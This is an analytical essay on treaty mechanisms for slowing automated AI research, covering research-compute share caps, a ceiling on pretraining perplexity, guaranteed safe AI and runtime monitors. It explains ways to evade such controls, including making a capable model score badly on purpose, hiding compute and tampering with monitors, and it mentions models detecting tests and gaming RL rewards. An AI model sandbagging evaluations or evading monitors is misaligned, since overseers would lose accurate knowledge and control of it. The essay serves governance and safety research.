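A treaty could make the rule easier to check by limiting which models run on research computers. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) discusses two such limits. A lag requires AI research to use only models that are at least a certain number of months old, and a freeze bars models above a set level of capability from such research. An inspector could keep a list of the approved models' fingerprints and check that no other model is running in the research cluster. This would turn much of the behavioral rule into a structural bound.

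The list would not stop a researcher from using the new model through the company's ordinary product. Negotiators could close that gap by making customers wait as well, at a considerable commercial cost. To enforce the waiting period, inspectors would also need to know what every other chip was doing, even though the rule specifies no amount of computation. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, points out that a cheater can get around almost any limit on AI research by doing the forbidden work on chips that nobody effectively monitors.

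### Limiting the share of computation used for research

Dean and Larsen make that account the basis of the rule. Instead of asking whether an AI did some piece of research, they would limit how much of a company's computation goes to research that makes AI more capable. Let K be the chip-hours spent on such work and T the total over the same period. The rule is then a resource bound:

K / T ≤ s

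In their example, K/T falls from 66 percent to 20 percent:

| Use of computation | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 64% | 19% |
| Customer use that feeds back into training | 2% | 1% |
| Other customer use | 19% | 51% |
| Classifiers that look for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

In each company's log, an entry for a research job would list the job's owner, chip type, hours, code and data. It would also list any AI agent that started the job and any jobs or agents that the job started, so that an auditor could trace a chain of automated experiments. An entry for inference would list the user's account, the model, the number of tokens, and the transcript, unless the company had promised the customer not to keep one. For customer use, it would also show whether the results later went into training.

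The company would next convert the hours on different chips into a common unit. People and AI classifiers would sort the work into categories and estimate how much capacity sat idle. About every two weeks, the company would publish the totals, the estimated error and short descriptions of perhaps 30 projects that it had not counted as capabilities research. It would choose the projects at random, with larger ones more likely to be picked. An outside auditor would check the disclosure. Dean and Larsen suggest that companies first include the disclosure in the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires, then move it to a document that carries real liability for false statements, such as their financial reports.

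If capabilities research made up 5 percent of the computation in the "other research" category, a random sample of 30 draws would have a 79 percent chance of including some of it. A reader would still have to recognize such a project from its description. Misclassifying research and using computers outside the log are among the ways to cheat that most worry Dean and Larsen. They propose extra audits meant to hold the error to about 6 percent.

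If that means six points of total computation, a company that reported 20 percent might really be using 26. To estimate how much the cut would slow progress, one can borrow a simple formula by Ryan Greenblatt, which appears in Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*:

progress ∝ L^0.55 × K^0.45

L is research labor, human or artificial, and K is again the computation for research. If L stays the same, cutting K from 66 to 20 slows progress to about 58 percent of its former rate, and cutting K to 26 slows it to about 66 percent. But AI systems that do research also run on chips, and Dean and Larsen count that computation toward the limit. If AI did all the research, the cut to 20 would shrink L along with K and slow progress to about 30 percent of its former rate. In this model, a share limit slows progress more when AI does more of the research.

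A percentage limit on research computing becomes less effective as a company's total computing capacity grows. A company that cuts its research share from 66 to 20 percent and then expands to 3.3 times as many chips can use as much computing for research as before. If its number of chips doubled every year, this would take about 21 months. A treaty could instead limit the chip-hours used for research, though a fixed limit would also become less effective as methods improved.

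Dean and Larsen roughly estimate that a 15 percent limit starting in January 2027 would delay a runaway acceleration by a year. They say this probably wouldn't be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and they would use the year to arrange something more lasting. elifland and romeo consider a share limit about as good as a waiting period or slightly better, and would ideally use both. The limit slows research immediately, while the waiting period has more of its effect later.

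### Deciding what counts as capabilities research

Dean and Larsen count any computation that improves capabilities, even if it also helps safety. The clearest cases are experimenting with new algorithms, preparing data, training stronger models, and running AI systems that help with these tasks. They admit they cannot give a precise definition, but argue that the exact line doesn't matter as long as nobody can use supposedly harmless computation to make AI much more capable.

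But that condition is hard to meet. Suppose a team builds tests of whether a model can attack a power grid. The tests help a safety team, but a training team could also use them to reward a model for attacking better. A method that makes inference more efficient benefits customers but also lets the company run more automated researchers on the same chips. If auditors count every such project against the company's allowance, managers may cut safety work first. If auditors exempt projects with a safety purpose, companies will describe other projects as safety work to get the exemption.

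The resource limit therefore still depends on auditors judging behavior when they sort the log. Checking the total is easy once they agree on the categories, but rivals may not agree. Auditors also need to read code and research plans that a government would consider extremely sensitive. Having trusted software sort the entries in a sealed room might help, if both states believed the software could recognize disguised research.

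Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, raises a different doubt, about whether the limit is needed to make AI safer. In Gan's economic model, a company divides its computation among capabilities research, safety research and customers. If going at full speed has a 75 percent chance of ending in catastrophe, moving computation from customers to safety research, mostly early on, reduces that risk to 51 percent without delaying any new capability. The best rule Gan tested that also cut capabilities research lowered the risk by less than one additional percentage point.

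This result depends on assumptions about how quickly safety research reduces danger, which nobody can measure well, and a 51 percent chance of catastrophe is high. But it draws attention to where the freed computation goes. In Dean and Larsen's example, 32 of the 46 freed points go to customers and only 7 to other research, including safety.

### How dangerous is the loop?

Controlling automated research is easier to justify than controlling most proxies, because the research is itself the process people fear. GovAI notes that only thousands of people work on frontier AI research, and that a company could add the equivalent of millions more by copying AI systems. A ban on automated research would also directly restrict the search for better methods, which a limit on training computation would not. However, it would do little about today's models, and a hacker attacking Siemens controllers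 does not need a model that improves itself.

Researchers disagree about whether AI systems that improve themselves would make progress keep accelerating. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, simulated AI research with a fixed stock of chips and human workers. Progress kept accelerating on its own in 49 percent of the simulations. For that to happen, AI systems had to take over more research tasks and need less computing power for tasks they could already do, and both changes had to be fast enough. The greatest source of uncertainty was how quickly efficiency improves, which outsiders know little about.

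Some evidence comes from inside Anthropic. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimated in November 2026 that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed 80 percent of the acceleration in Anthropic's research to AI. Tadepalli puts the figure at under 50 percent, arguing that a company has good reason to give its researchers more chips for experiments when they become more productive, and that the extra chips account for part of the acceleration. If Tadepalli is right, the case for limiting computation is stronger, and the case for limiting which models researchers may use is somewhat weaker.

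The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan is more skeptical. AI already writes nearly all the code at many software companies, yet their output has grown only moderately. He expects people to remain a bottleneck in research too, because much of the work between well-defined tasks is hard to specify. *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (Salib 2026) questions the standard argument that an AI would improve itself because more ability helps with almost any goal. Salib warns that governments that focus on unimportant routes to danger may miss the important ones. The paper's argument is a reason to worry less about a system secretly rewriting its own weights. It is less reassuring about automated research at AI companies, where people deliberately tell AI systems to do the work.

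### Ordinary software work

A ban broad enough to cover automated research may also cover a lot of ordinary programming. One reader of *A Narrow Path* predicted that its rule would be either too unpopular to adopt or too weak to be useful. The plan's defenders replied that the rule's term "found systems" excludes software that people write themselves, so most programs would be unaffected. The reader answered that the term would still include ChatGPT and nearly every other useful AI system. The reader seems to be right, because the definition exempts a hand-written program that makes training code run faster but does not clearly exempt a student who asks ChatGPT to fix a bug in that program.

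Reason makes a similar complaint about the American bill. Its sponsors said when they announced it that existing models "can automate research to build smarter AI". By that account, the bill would outlaw products already on sale. The penalties include up to 20 years in prison and apply even to people who were only reckless, so whether a developer goes to prison could depend on the meaning of "greatly accelerate." Casar has since said that a "skinny bill" aimed only at RSI would be a priority for the next Congress and might attract Republican support.

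A narrower rule would forbid only the complete loop, in which a model builds its successor, and that model the next, with no human intervention or understanding. It would still allow more limited uses of AI, such as making calculations on chips more efficient and writing code that filters data, which Amodei says Anthropic has done for years. Narayanan thinks a closed loop is a better target for regulation than a computation threshold, since human involvement is what keeps people in control. The narrower rule answers most of the objection about ordinary software, but it would be easy to evade. A company could pay someone to approve every proposal the AI made. An inspector could confirm that the employee clicked a button, but it would be much harder to show that they understood what they were approving.

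The share limit handles ordinary software better because nobody would have to decide whether a bug fix was the start of recursive self-improvement. Dean and Larsen would count data filtering as capabilities research, but a company could still do it within its allowance. The student's request would be logged as customer use.

### Would rival states agree?

The American bill is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, according to Cappelletti (2026) in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*. Amodei opposes stopping AI development altogether, partly because he fears that authoritarian states would get ahead. A waiting period or a share limit would be less restrictive. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, suggest starting with domestic rules and later extending them to other countries. They argue that this would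 slow China too, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to learn from and worse methods to steal.

Parrack (2026) estimates in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that the United States has about nine times as much AI computation as China. If both countries started with the split in Dean and Larsen's example and only the United States cut its research share to 20 percent, it would still have 2.7 times as much computation for research as China. The real margin might be smaller, because American companies compete with one another while China could pool its chips.

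For the same reason, China might reject an equal percentage for both countries, since that would preserve an American advantage of nine to one. Its negotiators would probably ask for an equal number of chip-hours instead. The United States would then have to cut its research far more than China would, and it would lose the advantage that made the percentage acceptable.

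## A ceiling on how well a model predicts text

A limit on research computing would leave the United States and China arguing about how many chips each may use. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist suggested limiting how well models predict text, which would not require counting chips. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) asked AI developers to measure this skill in their models and agree on common limits to it.

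The result is a single number, but inspectors have to test the model to get it, since a power meter or a register of chips won't provide it.

### How the score works

A language model reads text as tokens and gives a probability to every token that might come next. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the scoring with the sentence "I really like chocolate." The tester shows the model "I really like," looks up the probability it gave to "chocolate," and takes the negative natural logarithm. Doing this for every token and averaging the results gives the cross-entropy loss:

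L = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

Here N is the number of tokens predicted, and p is the probability the model gave to the correct token xᵢ after reading the tokens before it. Perplexity is e^L, so researchers also call the loss log-perplexity. Lower is better for both.

Suppose a model gives "really" a probability of 1/4, "like" 1/2 and "chocolate" 1/8. The negative logarithms are 1.39, 0.69 and 2.08, so their average, L, is 1.39 and the perplexity is 4. A model that always spread its probability equally over four words, one of them correct, would have the same perplexity. A better model that gave each of the three words a probability of 1/2 would have a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2.

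A good predictor is also a good compressor, because a program can store a token in about −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability the model gave that token. Pachocki believes that surprising new abilities come mainly from progress on compression, whatever other techniques developers add later. OpenAI therefore published its models' scores on a sample of its own code that it had kept out of training. The scores fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to under 0.8 for the newest models, according to *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026).

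| Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability of the right token | Model or level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% | GPT-3.5 |
| 0.904 | 2.47 | 40% | GPT-4o |
| 0.80 | 2.23 | 45% | Slightly worse than OpenAI's newest models |
| 0.70 | 2.01 | 50% | Top of the range that worries Pachocki |
| 0.68 | 1.97 | 51% | Bottom of that range |

The typical probability is a geometric mean over all tokens, and it understates progress because much of any computer program is easy to guess. If the model were already certain of nine tokens in ten, a fall of 0.1 in the average log loss would mean that it gave the correct answer 2.7 times as much probability on the remaining tokens.

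### What developers would agree to

Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" when log-perplexity reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, but does not know what they will be. He also expects that by then current auditing methods will work less well and models will more often recognize when they are being tested. Before anyone uses such a model, he wants developers to have shared norms for evaluating it and for attacking its safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use.

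Developers would commit not to cross this limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behavior reaches a concrete milestone, according to the passage quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026). Pachocki's example is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which are programs that check a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehavior. Further limits would follow, each with its own milestone.

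Stanciuc notes that Pachocki did not give the level of the first limit or a starting date. The range from 0.68 to 0.70 is a forecast of where new abilities will appear, although a limit just above it would be an obvious choice. The milestone is also unspecified and involves more judgment than the number.

The proposal has a clear advantage over a cap on training computation, which loosens as methods improve. A limit on loss does not loosen in this way, because a method that makes a model predict text better also lowers its loss. Ajeya Cotra of METR called perplexity a natural metric for limits. A colleague thought it much better than computation alone, because efficiency gains seemed to account for a large part of the recent acceleration in AI research.

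### A faster fall in 2026

METR's analysis of the OpenAI data, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), fitted two straight lines to the scores of 13 models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, or seven times as fast. The ratio depends on how one fits the lines, and Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) gives METR's range as four to ten.

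The difference in rates matters when choosing a limit. At 0.156 a year, successors to a model that scores 0.80 today would reach Pachocki's range in eight or nine months, compared with about five years at the older rate.

The fast rate may not last. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), on LessWrong, argued that the break mostly reflects a backlog. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from about March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition together. gw does not claim to know that this is the full explanation, but considers it the best one so far.

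The philosopher Toby Ord has a more basic worry, that the shape of the curve is an artifact of the measurement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, doubts this but says that OpenAI admits using only a small amount of test data. Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's. This is some evidence that the curve's shape is not purely an artifact.

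Two indexes that combine many tests of ability, one from Epoch AI and one from METR, show no matching break in early 2026. Techkoll reports that three METR researchers suggested a reason on December 5. They hypothesize that models also differ in how well they use a long series of output tokens, for example to reason through a problem, and that gains in this skill can raise test results while loss hardly changes. If they are right, loss measures only one of two things that make a model capable.

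### What reinforcement learning adds

Kaplan made a similar point the day before, when he published Anthropic's own loss curve in reply to Pachocki. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But he thinks it has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit, the first being that it misses reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining.

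GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports that their capability scores are 127 and 149, with reinforcement learning responsible for much of the gain. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists two more OpenAI models from the same comparison:

| Model | Log-perplexity (approximate) | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
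| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but scores 12 points lower. Going from GPT-4o to GPT-4.5 cut the loss by 0.028 and added 10 points. At that rate, the 0.002 difference in loss between GPT-4o and o3 would explain less than one of the 22 points between them. Epoch AI found that the best models' scores on a similar index had risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared, so 22 points is roughly a year and a half of progress. Anthropic's models show a smaller version of the same effect. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet have nearly equal losses but score 130, 133 and 140.

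OpenAI's history suggests that a limit on loss might not have restrained developers much. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-5.2 had about the same loss as GPT-4, which came out almost three years earlier. If developers had agreed in 2023 to stop just past GPT-4's level, OpenAI would have had to give up GPT-4.5 but could probably have built the rest of its models up to GPT-5.2.

Kaplan expects a limit to push developers toward more reinforcement learning, which he thinks might be more dangerous than the pretraining it replaces. A model rewarded for high scores can learn to cheat on the scoring, and training a model to predict text doesn't encourage cheating in quite the same way. Another drawback is that a developer can shift a model's loss by changing how it trains the model or formats the test.

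*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) warned that governments were writing AI laws on the assumption that larger pretraining runs were the path to more advanced AI, just as companies were turning to reasoning. Its warning about relying on pretraining alone has held up better than its suggestion that pretraining might be reaching its limits, which OpenAI's 2026 scores contradict. Pachocki listed advances outside pretraining among four problems with his idea, and his phrase "perplexity and other measurements" would allow a second limit on abilities gained after pretraining.

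### Comparing one company's score with another's

Companies cannot yet compare their models' losses directly, because each tests its models on its own private code. Any model will have a lower loss on code that is easier to predict.

They also divide text into tokens differently. Two models might predict the same 4,000-byte file equally well, with logarithms that add up to 800 for each. If one company's software splits the file into 1,000 tokens, its model has a loss of 0.80. If the other's splits it into 1,250 tokens, its model has a loss of 0.64. The second model's loss would be below Pachocki's entire range, although it predicts the file no better than the first.

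Davidmanheim says that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so a limit on loss per token would stop Anthropic sooner. Several OpenAI employees replied that nobody had proposed such a crude rule and that adjusting for the difference was not hard. They are right about the arithmetic, since dividing total loss by bytes instead of tokens gives 0.2 for both models in the example. It is somewhat unclear whether OpenAI's own curve makes this kind of adjustment, because the company changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

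The ceiling also requires a shared test set. Larsen, Lifland and Westover think a reasonable third party could make one fairly easily (*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, 2026). The text would have to be new or secret, because a model scores unusually well on text it saw in training. The choice of text would also matter, because a test made entirely of code would restrict a company that specializes in code more than one whose models are best at medicine or conversation.

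### Gaming a test that rewards failure

A company that cheats on a benchmark usually trains its model on the answers to raise its score. Under a ceiling, it would instead want a capable model to score badly. Larsen and colleagues give the extreme example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. The model could still be extremely capable, but its perplexity would be infinite on any text that contains a Z, since −ln p grows without limit as p approaches zero.

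Anyone would notice that trick. A less obvious one is to have the model spread a tenth of its probability evenly over its whole vocabulary. This multiplies the probability of nearly every correct token by about 0.9 and adds 0.105 to the loss, enough to raise it from 0.70 to 0.80. The model's first choice for each token stays the same, and its owner can reverse the change at any time.

An auditor who found it could reverse it too. Larsen and colleagues propose that auditors read the training code and data, and try to recover hidden ability by training the model a little further. But they admit that some cases have no clear answer. A developer might have good technical reasons to train a model to predict several tokens at once, or to fill in gaps in the middle of a text. The model's score on ordinary prediction might then get worse without any intent to cheat. A developer could also choose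 training data that raise the loss in a way that further training does not easily undo.

On LessWrong, Zach Stein-Perlman called perplexity very easy to manipulate. Davidmanheim agreed that deliberate sabotage would be simple, but thought most other plausible measures would be even easier to game. Similarly, Larsen and colleagues consider a concrete number less open to abuse than a promise to write a convincing safety case. They expect people would catch the worst gaming and amend the standard.

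### Progress that accumulates unused

A company barred from training a better model can still work out how to train one. Larsen and colleagues call this unused knowledge an overhang. If a limit held loss at 0.70 for a year while research continued at the recent rate, the first model trained after the limit ended might have a loss near 0.54. Users and safety researchers would face a year's worth of improvement all at once. The 0.54 figure is a rough extrapolation, because a model's loss cannot fall below a minimum set by the unpredictability of the text itself, and nobody knows what that minimum is.

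The company's unused methods might also leak or be stolen. Stein-Perlman predicts that if China stole them, the companies would probably abandon the limit at once. For that reason, he would rather restrict AI research than the resulting models, and he ranks limits on research computation first and delays in using new models second.

Larsen and colleagues reply that nearly every way of slowing AI builds up some capacity for faster progress later. A company that moves chips from research to serving customers can move them back, and one that waits to use a new model for research still has the model. Pachocki's version would build up somewhat less of this capacity than a ceiling on all abilities, because developers could keep using reinforcement learning. But allowing reinforcement learning also weakens the limit. Larsen and colleagues think it plausible that today's pretrained models are already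 good enough for reinforcement learning to turn one into a superhuman AI researcher, which could then build smarter systems without breaking the limit.

They still favor the proposal, even as a simple pause of a few months in training models with lower perplexity. A delay does harm only if the faster progress afterward outweighs the time gained, and a limit that companies lift gradually, or never lift, might not produce a sudden jump. They also hope that a first real standard would make later ones easier to add, starting with limits on research into pretraining methods. Their support depends on having a reasonable third party judge compliance, and Pachocki did not name one.

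There is a fairly good case for starting with an imperfect ceiling if the parties are a few American companies that want to slow down and can revise the rule every few months. Two rival governments would find the rule harder to revise, and each would have more reason to look for a way around it.

### A ceiling between rival states

Pachocki addressed his proposal to companies, and no one who debated it in November and December suggested making it a treaty clause. Such a clause might forbid either state from training a model to a loss per byte below an agreed figure.

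The two governments would first have to agree on the test data. Neither would trust a set that the other had written alone, because the author could secretly train its models to do badly on it. Each state could instead write half, give the other a hash of its half before training begins, and reveal the text only when the test takes place. The hash would prove that nobody had changed the text. They would probably also disagree about the language, because a low loss brings a state closer to the limit. Each would want the test in the other's language, which its own models predict less well.

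The test takes little computation. A model performs about two operations per weight for each token, so scoring a million tokens with a model of 100 billion weights takes around 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, or eight minutes on one chip at the rate used for the computation clause. The sealed room in Cankaya's design, which would hold both states' computers and release only a verdict, would suit this test. A state would have to supply the model as it stood at the end of pretraining, because later training can change its loss. A state that mixed pretraining with reinforcement learning might have no such version to supply.

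Finding every model that needs testing would be much harder. A state could submit a mediocre model and keep a better one in an undeclared data center, so inspectors would still need the chip inventory that the rule seemed to make unnecessary. Testing a finished model also comes too late to stop its owner from copying it. Inspectors at a declared site could lessen this problem by testing saved copies of the model during training. Because loss usually falls gradually, they could stop the run as it neared the limit.

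A pass-or-fail result would reveal very little to a rival, because it shows only which side of the line a model is on. An exact score is more sensitive, and Pachocki acknowledged that publishing OpenAI's scores gave competitors a clearer picture of its position. If the treaty also required states to report training computation, the score and the computation together would show how efficient a state's methods were. Raschka would like to see OpenAI's chart redrawn with training FLOP for this kind of reason, and an intelligence agency would presumably want the same information.

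Checking for gaming would reveal far more, since auditors need the training code, the data and the model. Companies already hesitate to let the public see such evidence. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove information that could speed up other developers. METR had at least seen the evidence, and in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic plans to go further by giving evaluators from several organizations access comparable to that of its own risk teams. A company can choose evaluators it trusts, but a government would have to choose from its rival's officials or people its rival had approved. The states could therefore keep their methods private only by accepting a test that was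 easy to cheat.

A government's willingness to accept the limit would depend on whether it was ahead. The leading state would reach the limit first and have to wait while the other caught up, so the clause would currently appeal more to China than to the United States. The United States might still accept if it expected to keep its lead through reinforcement learning, but reinforcement learning is also the way around the limit. If both governments had to agree that monitoring had reached the milestone for lifting the limit, the one behind could withhold its consent until it had caught up. Stein-Perlman doubts that anyone knows how to obtain strong evidence that it is safe to resume, so a government that refused for selfish reasons could always give a respectable argument for refusing.

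Either state could also leave the agreement quickly, because it would still have its chips and any methods it had developed but not used. gw cites outside estimates that the largest training runs take three to four months, so the other state would have that much warning if inspectors noticed the run on its first day.

A model whose loss stayed above the limit could still help someone attack a power grid. Average loss on a sample of code does not distinguish a model that refuses to write a script for sabotaging Siemens controllers from one that writes it on request. In *Perplexity cannot serve as a frontier safety gate*, O’Shei (2026) prefers testing in isolated environments whether models complete dangerous tasks and respect limits on their access. Those tests measure the potential for harm much more directly, but each covers only the situations its designers chose.

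## Proving that an AI system will never take a forbidden action

Unlike a test, a proof could in principle cover every situation. The most ambitious plan for obtaining such proofs is called guaranteed safe AI. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes building each guarantee from three parts. A safety specification states mathematically which effects of an AI system are acceptable. A world model describes how the system's outputs change its surroundings. A verifier checks that the system meets the specification within that model and produces a certificate that other people can check.

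The certificate might show that a violation is impossible, or only that its probability is below some figure. Dalrymple and colleagues grade verifiers from 0, for no guarantee, to 10, for a proof short enough for people to read. They rate ad hoc testing 1 and think strong guarantees start at 8.

Rival states might like this plan because checking a proof is much easier than finding one. A proof checker can be just a few hundred lines of code, so each side could write its own. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, by Ammann, argues that governments could audit such guarantees without trusting each other, which is much harder with test results.

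### Two valves and mass harm

Suppose an AI system runs a water-treatment plant. Valve A releases an acid and valve B releases bleach, and the two give off chlorine gas if they mix. The rule is that both valves must never be open together. If a(t) and b(t) equal 1 when a valve is open at time t and 0 when it is fully shut, the specification is

a(t) × b(t) = 0 for every t

The world model has to describe how the valves respond to orders. If each valve takes an unpredictable two to five seconds to close, the model needs to specify only the five-second maximum.

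Engineers could put a small program, called an interlock, between the AI system and the valves. The interlock passes on an order to open one valve only if the other has been set to closed for at least five seconds, which gives it time to close. Both valves start closed. Whenever one opens, the other has already closed, and the interlock blocks any order to reopen it until the first has had time to close. The two valves can therefore never be open at the same time.

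That proof does not mention the AI system, so it holds whatever orders the system gives. Dalrymple and colleagues allow for this, since their verifier can check a system's outputs and the system can remain a black box.

The proof does depend on the world model, which would be wrong if a valve stuck open or a technician opened one by hand. If the model fails with probability at most ε at each of n steps, the rule holds throughout with probability at least

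(1 − ε)ⁿ

With one step a second and ε at one in a billion, the plant has at least a 97 percent chance of running safely for a year. With ε at one in a million, the guaranteed chance of running safely for even a single day is only 92 percent.

A much broader rule would forbid an AI system from ever helping anyone cause mass harm. Specifying this rule requires a definition of harm, and people disagree about borderline cases. Whether a piece of advice does harm also depends on many facts about the world. The drafters could instead forbid advice that the system believes is harmful, but then someone would need a reliable way to read its beliefs. They could also choose a proxy that is easier to measure, but Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a proxy may stop tracking harm once a capable system optimizes for it, a problem known as Goodhart's law.

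The world model is harder still, because it has to cover what readers do with the system's answers. One way to handle unpredictable people is to require the rule to hold for everything they might do. This works well for the valves, since the interlock is safe even if an operator presses buttons at random. For a chatbot, this requirement would rule out almost all useful lessons in chemistry or programming, because somebody could misuse them.

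Ammann does not consider the approach promising for chatbots, but thinks it suits the control of electrical grids and supply chains. It would therefore cover only part of the conduct clause about the grid. Developers might be able to prove that an AI system operating a grid will never disconnect the wrong line, but they could not prove that a chatbot will never explain to someone how to do so.

### Rice's theorem

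No program can correctly tell an inspector, for every AI system, whether the system's code will ever lead it to break a given rule. The mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved this in 1953. His theorem applies to every property of what a program computes that some programs have and others lack.

A checker that could always determine whether a program will ever send the order to open both valves could also determine whether any program P eventually finishes. For any P, one could write a new program, Q, that runs P in a sealed simulation and sends the order if and only if P finishes. The checker's verdict on Q would then reveal whether P finishes. But Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can determine this for every P.

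The theorem rules out a universal checker that always gives an answer and is always right. People can still prove things about particular programs, such as the interlock, or build a checker that sometimes answers "unknown." A treaty could treat "unknown" as a failure, which would oblige developers to build systems simple enough to verify. Programmers already have a version of this called proof-carrying code, in which a program comes with a proof that the recipient's computer checks before running the program.

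Rice's theorem also assumes that programs can use unlimited memory. A language model with fixed weights that accepts at most 1,000 tokens has a finite number of possible inputs, so a checker could in principle try them all, but there are around 10⁵⁰⁰⁰, far too many to try in practice. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) shows more generally that if a verifier sees only a model's answers, the number of questions it needs in the worst case grows in proportion to the number of possible inputs.

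A verifier that can read the weights may do much better, but this is not guaranteed. According to *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026), checking even a common, simple type of network is NP-complete. In practice, verifiers that always reach an answer can need time that grows exponentially with the network's size. An AI agent that keeps notes and runs for months is even harder to verify, because its growing store of notes makes it more like the unlimited programs in Rice's theorem.

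### What a meter can enforce

Resource bounds avoid this difficulty because they concern how a program runs, whatever it computes. Although nobody can always predict whether a program will finish, anyone can find out whether it finishes within 10²⁶ operations by running it and counting, and a meter that can cut the power can stop it from going further. The meter's designers do not have to understand the model. The same meter would work on a weather-forecasting program or a superintelligence, as long as the system could not tamper with it or persuade someone to switch the meter off.

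Some behavioral rules have the same advantage. Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, identified which rules a monitor can enforce by watching a system's steps and halting it just before a forbidden one. The monitor must be able to judge each run without knowing what the system might have done in other runs. Nothing that happens later can excuse a violation, and every violation must become visible after a finite number of steps. Computer scientists call such rules safety properties, which roughly require that some particular bad thing never happens.

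| Rule | Can a monitor enforce it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Use no more than 10²⁶ FLOP | Yes | A running total shows when to stop |
| Never open both valves | Yes | Every order passes through the interlock |
| Never contact a controller at another site | Yes | The monitor can see where messages are going |
| Never leak a secret through patterns in the answers | No | A leak depends on what the answers would otherwise have been |
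| Serve every customer eventually | No | Service could always come later |
| Never help cause mass harm | No | The harm happens later, somewhere else |

The conduct clause is unenforceable because a monitor must be able to stop the forbidden event, and an AI system's answer may have left the data center months before anyone uses it to do damage. The word "never" is not the problem, since a rule that mass harm must not happen seems to have the right form for a monitor to enforce.

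Deadlines cause a similar problem. A monitor can keep a system from taking more than 1,000 steps to respond by halting it at the limit, but it cannot ensure a response within 1,000 seconds because it cannot stop time from passing. If a treaty required operators to report an accident within a day, a monitor could record a late report but could not prevent one.

Negotiators could replace a broad rule with a stricter one whose violations are visible at the interface. Schneider points out that a monitor enforcing the stricter rule also enforces the looser one, though it blocks some acceptable behavior. Forbidding AI agents to contact controllers at other sites would stop them from attacking a grid directly. It would also prevent a utility from using an agent for remote maintenance, and an agent could still give a script to a human attacker.

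Even if a rule is suitable, the system must be unable to tamper with the monitor, and the monitor must cover every route to the forbidden act. Schneider warns that a system may have many ways to send a message, some of them "buried deep within the bowels of the target." At the water plant, engineers would have to find every cable and wireless link that could carry a command to a valve.

Monitors used together enforce all their rules at once, so two rival states could each install one. But a device that can halt a power station's controller would also be an effective weapon, so a government would probably insist on operating the device itself while its rival inspected the design.

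A proof might be more useful for a monitor than for the AI model, because a monitor can be small and simple. Ammann gives the example of seL4, an operating-system kernel that engineers have formally verified. Dalrymple and colleagues list some comparatively easy early targets, including AI hardware that provably works only in certain places, stops after a set time or can be throttled remotely. Such proofs would support the limits on resources and structure that earlier proposals rely on.

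### How far proofs about neural networks reach

Researchers can also prove properties of neural networks themselves, and they hold an annual competition for programs that do this. Eight teams took part in 2025, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). Eleven teams submitted programs in 2026. For each problem, a program receives a network, a range of inputs and a property. It must either prove that the property holds for every input in the range or find an input for which it doesn't. Programs earn 10 points for a correct answer and lose 150 for a wrong one.

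The simplest method follows a range of values through the network, one layer at a time. Vorobyov and Ilyushin give an example with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between −1 and 1. One layer computes y₁ = x₁ + x₂ and y₂ = x₁ − x₂, which both lie between −2 and 2. The next layer adds them. If the verifier treats y₁ and y₂ as unrelated, it calculates that their sum lies between −4 and 4. But the sum is 2x₁, so its true range is −2 to 2. The wider range is correct, but the excess width can grow quickly over many layers.

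Better methods track how each value depends on the original inputs. If the resulting bounds are still too loose, the verifier splits the problem into cases, such as one where a certain neuron is active and one where it is not. A network with 300 neurons could require up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, although good bounds eliminate most of them early.

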